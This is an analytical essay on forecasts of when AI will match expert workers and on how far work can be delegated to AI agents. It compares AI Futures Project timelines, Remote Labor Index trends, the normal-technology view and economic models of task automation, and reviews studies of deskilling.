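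By August the group saw serious weaknesses in this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they estimate how fast uplift minus 1 doubles. An uplift of 1.5 would become 2 after one doubling, 3 after two and 5 after three.

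The biggest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast (2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.74). Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model.

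They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as the point at which an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Better AI would then do more of the research that improves AI further. The same general models also draft contracts and analyze accounts, so other professions would soon have more capable agents too.

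| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

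The dates rely heavily on evidence about one company, so their agreement means less than it would if the estimates were independent. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report their single biggest source. METR's estimate of the acceleration fell from a factor of 2 to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.3 instead of 1.7. The group also published quickly because it considered the news urgent, and it warned that its modeling might contain errors.

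### Extrapolating the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index measures delegation more directly, though more narrowly, because it counts paid projects that AI completes to a professional standard. The top score rose from 2.5% in late October 2025 to 15.8% about eight months later. When the score would reach 50% depends on how one extends the trend.

The score rose by 13.3 percentage points in eight months, or 1.67 a month. If it keeps rising at that rate, the remaining 34.2 points would take another 20.5 months, until about March 2028.

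Scores on a test often follow an S-shaped curve instead, rising slowly at first, fastest around 50%, and slowly again near 100%. A constant gain in log-odds produces this shape:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds of the automation rate p are −3.66 when p is 2.5%, −1.67 when it is 15.8% and zero when it is 50%. They rose by about 0.25 a month. At that pace, p would reach 50% after another 6.7 months, around January 2027. The two methods use the same two scores but give dates 14 months apart.

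Fable 5's score of 15.8% is a revised figure. Its first published score was 16.1%, based on 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the evaluation, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Using 16.1% instead moves the dates by less than three weeks. If Fable 5 had failed every missing project, its score would have been 14.6%, and the dates would move to February 2027 and June 2028.

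The choice of model and starting date matters much more.

| Latest score used | 50% at a constant gain in log-odds | 50% at a constant gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 15.8%, Fable 5, mid-2026 ($150 per project) | January 2027 | March 2028 |
| 8.3%, Opus 4.8, mid-2026 ($50 per project) | October 2027 | Spring 2031 |
| 4.2%, Opus 4.6, February 2026 | November 2027 | Early 2034 |

The same calculation in February 2026 would have given a much later date for the score to reach 50%. A single strong model made the S-curve date ten months earlier and the straight-line date about six years earlier.

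Changes in the test conditions make all these dates less reliable. The latest agents had more time and money, better software and a critic, so part of the 13.3-point rise came from the setup. The evaluators can't repeat most of the gain from the setup, because the Center for AI Safety chose budgets that most projects would not use up, so more money might add little. If the 2025 agents had worked under the new conditions, they would probably have scored above 2.5%, and both trends would be flatter.

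On the other hand, companies will keep improving scaffolds, so a forecast of what clients can delegate should include some gains from them. The starting score is also imprecise because it represents six successful projects, and sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 1% to 5%. The projects that agents still fail may also be harder than the ones they can now complete.

### The case for slow or partial expansion

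The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the economy over a long time. Their argument doesn't depend on models ceasing to improve. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people who came to agree with them because GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood the thesis.

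Narayanan developed the argument in a July 2026 keynote, published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He distinguishes four stages: better models, products built on them, early adoption, and the reorganization of work. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric ones and gained little. They took about 40 years to learn to rearrange the whole factory around electric power, which could be delivered wherever a machine needed it. Narayanan expects reorganizing work around AI to take decades too, and thinks that even software companies have yet to begin.

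He also argues that agents are less reliable than their scores suggest. Suppose an agent handles 70% of insurance claims correctly. If it always succeeds on the same 70 kinds of claim out of 100, the insurer can let it handle those alone. If it fails unpredictably on 30% of every kind, someone has to check every claim. The agent would get the same score on common benchmarks in either case. When his team measured consistency, robustness to small changes, and similar qualities separately from accuracy, they found that reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while accuracy had risen dramatically.

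Much of what experts know is also hard to give to a model, because they have never written it down. An accountant may know which clients say "urgent" only when they mean it, or which suppliers' invoices need extra checking. Models can learn some of this tacit knowledge, as the customer support assistant did from the best employees' chats. But companies have to record the work first, so a model can't learn much from unrecorded conversations in a corridor.

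Liability raises the standard further. Suppose a lawyer charges $1,000 to draft a contract, an AI does it for $20, and a serious mistake costs the client $200,000. Using the AI without a check saves $980, which outweighs the cost of additional mistakes only if the rate of serious mistakes rises by less than 0.49 percentage points (980 / 200,000). If the lawyer makes a serious mistake in 0.5% of contracts, the AI's error rate must be below about 1%. An AI with a 2% error rate would not be worth using without a lawyer's check, even if it were free. If its error rate fell to 0.8%, unchecked delegation would make financial sense, so steady improvement in AI can produce an abrupt change in how much work is delegated.

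Narayanan divides software work into deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering a product that someone can answer for. AI speeds up only the execution, which he puts at about a third of the work, so the remaining work limits the total gain. He expects many other professions to follow, with people spending less time producing work and more time evaluating it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on November 10. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organizational change will set the pace. They also see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended tasks. In their first test of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

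If agents can't do such research, the feedback loop in the AI Futures Project's argument would be weaker. But AI could still accelerate research by writing code and running experiments while people choose the questions, as already happens at Anthropic and OpenAI. METR estimated the total effect, so its estimate could hold even if agents can't write good papers alone.

The comparison with electricity also has limits. Factory owners had to buy motors and rebuild their factories, whereas anyone with a computer can try an AI model the day it comes out. More than half of US employees already use AI at work. New companies can organize themselves around agents from the start and take business from older firms that are slow to change. Still, Anthropic's customers said in interviews that changing who did what was much harder than adopting a tool, which supports Narayanan's view of existing firms.

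Some of his examples of stable employment now look weaker. He cites human translators, whose numbers have held up for years even though machine translation is very good, but translation postings on Upwork fell by 20% in 2025. Clients may be delegating small translation jobs to AI while the total number of translators stays roughly the same.

### What economic theory adds

If AI takes over more tasks, experts' work could become either more or less valuable. The Carnegie Endowment, a policy research organization, reduces the debate about jobs to two questions: when AI will complete many work tasks reliably, and how strong the forces that create new jobs are. Three economic models help answer the second.

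Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat the economy as a range of tasks that changes over time. Automation moves old tasks from people to machines, while new tasks appear that people do better. In the simplest version, tasks run from N − 1 to N, machines do every task up to I, and workers' share of total income is

labor share = N − I

If machines do the lower 40% of tasks, workers receive 60% of income. If automation then raises I by 0.1 and no new tasks appear, the workers' share falls to 50%. If new tasks also raise N by 0.1, the share stays at 60%.

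Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that in the US between 1947 and 1987, automation reduced the demand for labor by about 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by about 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, the loss grew to 0.70% a year and the gain shrank to 0.35%. New tasks therefore won't necessarily make up for automated ones. Instructing agents, testing them and maintaining what they build are new tasks, and OpenAI and Upwork found that clients were combining skills in new ways. But agents may learn to do these tasks too.

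Acemoglu expects modest effects from AI. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that firms could profitably apply AI to 4.6% of tasks within ten years and save an average of 14.4% of the cost of each, which would raise productivity by about 0.66% (0.046 × 0.144). The calculation uses the 2023 exposure scores and savings from early experiments with chatbots. If firms applied AI to 20% of tasks and saved 30% of the cost of each, the same formula would give 6%.

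Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that automation's effect on pay and employment depends on which tasks it removes from a job. If it removes the simple tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify and their pay rises. If it removes the hard tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so pay falls and employment can grow. In their example, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both lost routine tasks to computers after 1980. Accounting clerks lost mainly the less expert parts of their work, and their numbers fell while their pay rose. Inventory clerks lost more of the expert parts, and their numbers rose while their pay fell.

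AI could raise or lower the expertise needed within the same profession, depending on which tasks it takes over. A lawyer who delegates formatting and citation checks is left with harder work on average. But if AI writes the legal argument and the lawyer only collects documents from the client, someone with less training could replace the lawyer.

The freelance market fits part of this theory. In the UCLA study that SmarterArticles describes, education and experience became less useful for predicting who gets work, and demand shifted toward cheaper freelancers, as one would expect if AI had taken over the expert tasks. The theory would then predict more people in these fields, but demand for their work fell by about 7%. Clients may have handed whole projects to AI, leaving no work for less expert people. In payroll data, employment has fallen among young workers and grown among experienced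 ones, as the theory would predict if AI had mainly taken over simple tasks. But the theory would also predict that pay in those occupations would rise relative to others, and it hasn't.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) is about jobs whose tasks depend on one another. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In these jobs, one badly done task ruins the product, so economists multiply the qualities of the tasks rather than adding them.

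Suppose a consultant has three hours for three tasks, the quality of each task equals the number of hours spent on it, and output is the product of the three qualities. Spending one hour on each gives an output of 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. An AI can do any of the tasks at a quality of 0.6. If it does one, the consultant can spend 1.5 hours on each of the others, and output rises to 0.6 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.35, even though the AI does its task worse than the consultant did. If it does two, output falls to 0.6 × 0.6 × 3 = 1.08. Delegating a second task raises output only if the AI's quality exceeds 0.75, and delegating the last one raises it only if the AI's quality exceeds 3, which is the quality the consultant would reach by spending all three hours on that task.

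So experts can gain from delegation as long as they keep at least one task on which the result depends. The example assumes that quality keeps rising with the time spent on a task, which is often untrue. If the consultant couldn't raise the quality of the other two tasks above 1, giving the first to the AI would lower output to 0.6. Gans and Goldfarb also argue that when tasks depend on one another, exposure scores, which average over tasks, exaggerate how many workers AI will displace.

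These accounts have different implications for experienced workers and beginners.

| Account | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Direct AI for a few years at most, until it can do all white-collar work | Have little time to build a career before that point |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Spend more time deciding, evaluating and taking responsibility | Need to learn judgment as well as technical skills |
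| Acemoglu and Restrepo | Benefit if new tasks arise as fast as AI takes old ones | Struggle if AI takes entry-level tasks before new ones appear |
| Autor and Thompson | Earn more if AI takes simple tasks, and less if it takes hard ones | Find it harder to enter if AI takes simple tasks, and easier if it takes hard ones |
| Gans and Goldfarb | Earn more while they still do the tasks that limit quality | Benefit only if they can do those tasks well |

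In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the share of new hires at the top 15 technology companies with at most one year of experience to stay close to its current low level in 2026, 2030 and 2040. Some experts named AI as a cause.

### From self-contained tasks to whole jobs

Part of the disagreement is about whether success on tests carries over to whole jobs. Brand and Burnham doubt that it does, because the tests leave out the policies, strategy and conversations that surround a task at work. Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own jobs support this doubt, since even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of what Hong would expect of an employee.

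Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores outpace economic effects. Researchers often design benchmarks to separate new models from old ones, without comparing either to people. They choose tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models specifically to do well on the tests.

This gap may shrink as models learn to gather context for themselves. Agents failed all of Epoch researcher Anson Ho's tasks in February 2026, but he doesn't expect them to still fail every one by the end of the decade. Companies could also delegate more without an AI that fits into an existing job, by giving agents the self-contained parts and having one person handle the context for several projects.

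### Whether AI can check AI's work

If people must check everything AI produces, their attention will limit how much they can delegate, but that limit becomes much weaker if AI can do the checking. In the Remote Labor Index, a critic agent improved the work that other agents submitted, so AI can already do some useful checking. But an AI judge was far too lenient when deciding whether to accept the finished work.

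Because of that leniency, a client who relied on the judge would mostly be paying for unacceptable work. In the published figures, the judge approved 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while human judges approved 8.3%. Even if the judge had approved every project that the humans did, a client should reject at least 56% of the projects it approved (10.5 / 18.8). For GPT-5.5, the share would be at least 65%.

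Checking is easier to delegate where a computer can test the result, as in much of programming. Two AI reviewers can also catch more faults than one if they make different mistakes. If each misses 20% of faults and their misses are independent, only 4% get past both, but the figure stays at 20% if they always miss the same ones. Models trained on similar data may well miss the same kinds of faults.

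Narayanan thinks evaluation is especially hard to automate because each profession needs its own standards, and someone has to decide what good work is. He considers it a trap to let AI take over peer review of research papers, because people would give up control over the direction of the field. His objection would apply even if the AI reviewers were accurate.

### Whether directing agents takes expertise

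The evidence on whether people still need expertise to use AI well seems contradictory. Beginners gained most from the customer support assistant, but in Claude Code sessions beginners did worse than people who knew the subject.

The support assistant supplied expertise that beginners lacked, whereas a person directing a coding agent has to say what the program should do and recognize when it does something else. A nurse who can't program might still specify staff-scheduling software better than a software engineer could. Expertise in the subject may therefore stay valuable longer than skill in carrying out the work.

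A better agent could also reduce the need for subject expertise by asking good questions. In the sales-tax example, the engineer had to know that manufacturers' coupons follow different rules. If the agent looked up the tax law and asked which kind of discount the shop offered, the engineer would need to know less, but someone would still have to notice if the agent relied on the wrong state's law.

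### Whether people lose the skill to supervise

People who delegate a task practice it less, so they may become worse at judging how well it is done. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterward. The study compared two periods and didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in patients or workload might explain part of the fall.

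Airline pilots have a longer history with automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a simulator. Their hands-on flying remained mostly sound, but many struggled to keep track of the plane's position without a map display, plan the next steps or recognize a failed instrument. Pilots need these skills to take over from an autopilot, and people need similar skills to supervise an AI agent.

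Other studies concern people who never learned the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar code library, and randomly gave some an AI assistant. Those with AI weren't significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterward, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Participants who asked the AI for explanations did better than those who mostly had it write the code.

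The design of the tool can also matter. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students. A standard GPT-4 chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48%, but students who had used it scored 17% lower on a later exam without it than students who had never had access. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help largely avoided this harm.

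None of these studies followed professionals through years of supervising current agents, so they can't show how fast experts lose the ability to notice an agent's mistakes. They give more reason to worry about beginners, who may never acquire that ability. Narayanan describes a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for tasks they haven't mastered and then lose what little skill they had. He tries to master a task before delegating it. Companies could require similar practice, as airlines do when they send pilots back to the simulator, but the practice would take up some of the time that AI saves.

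The loss of skill will matter less if AI becomes good at checking work. Few people worry that accountants have become slower at long division, because calculators almost never make mistakes. But an AI agent that is wrong in one case out of 50 needs a supervisor who can find that case.

### Forecasts with different definitions

Forecasts of when AI will match experts differ by more than 20 years, and they also describe different events.

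| Source | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | "Automated Coder": an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Mid-2028 (one author's median) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | "Superhuman AI Researcher": a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 |
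| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | "Top-Expert-Dominating AI": AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Artificial general intelligence, as defined below | Median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Its definition of artificial general intelligence requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The baseline is people's performance in 2025, and the system may cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labor.

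The panel predicted the year in which more than half its members would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is roughly 40% (0.8 × 0.5), so the typical expert thinks the date by which such a system is more likely than not is later than 2050.

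Differences in definition explain little of the gap between the panel's forecast and the AI Futures Project's. The Project's Top-Expert-Dominating AI must beat the best experts at virtually everything, which is harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of tasks, yet the group expects it decades earlier. The panel's conditions on cost, commercial release and agreement among its members would add some delay, but probably not 20 years.

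Timing explains some of the rest, because the panel answered about six months before METR's report on Anthropic. The panel has also been too cautious about some tests. The median expert expected METR's 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but it had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Experts expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2028, both far later than the recent doubling rate implies.

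The AI Futures Project has also revised its dates sharply. In April, one of its authors put the Automated Coder in mid-2028, and by November the whole group expected the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Frequent updates are reasonable when the evidence changes quickly, but they show that these dates can move substantially within seven months.

A business can delegate more work to AI before any system meets one of these definitions. A law firm could delegate most of its document review to a system that is very bad at negotiating. An AI that did meet the panel's definition might have few buyers at first, since a system that costs five times as much as a lawyer would have to be much faster or better to be worth using.
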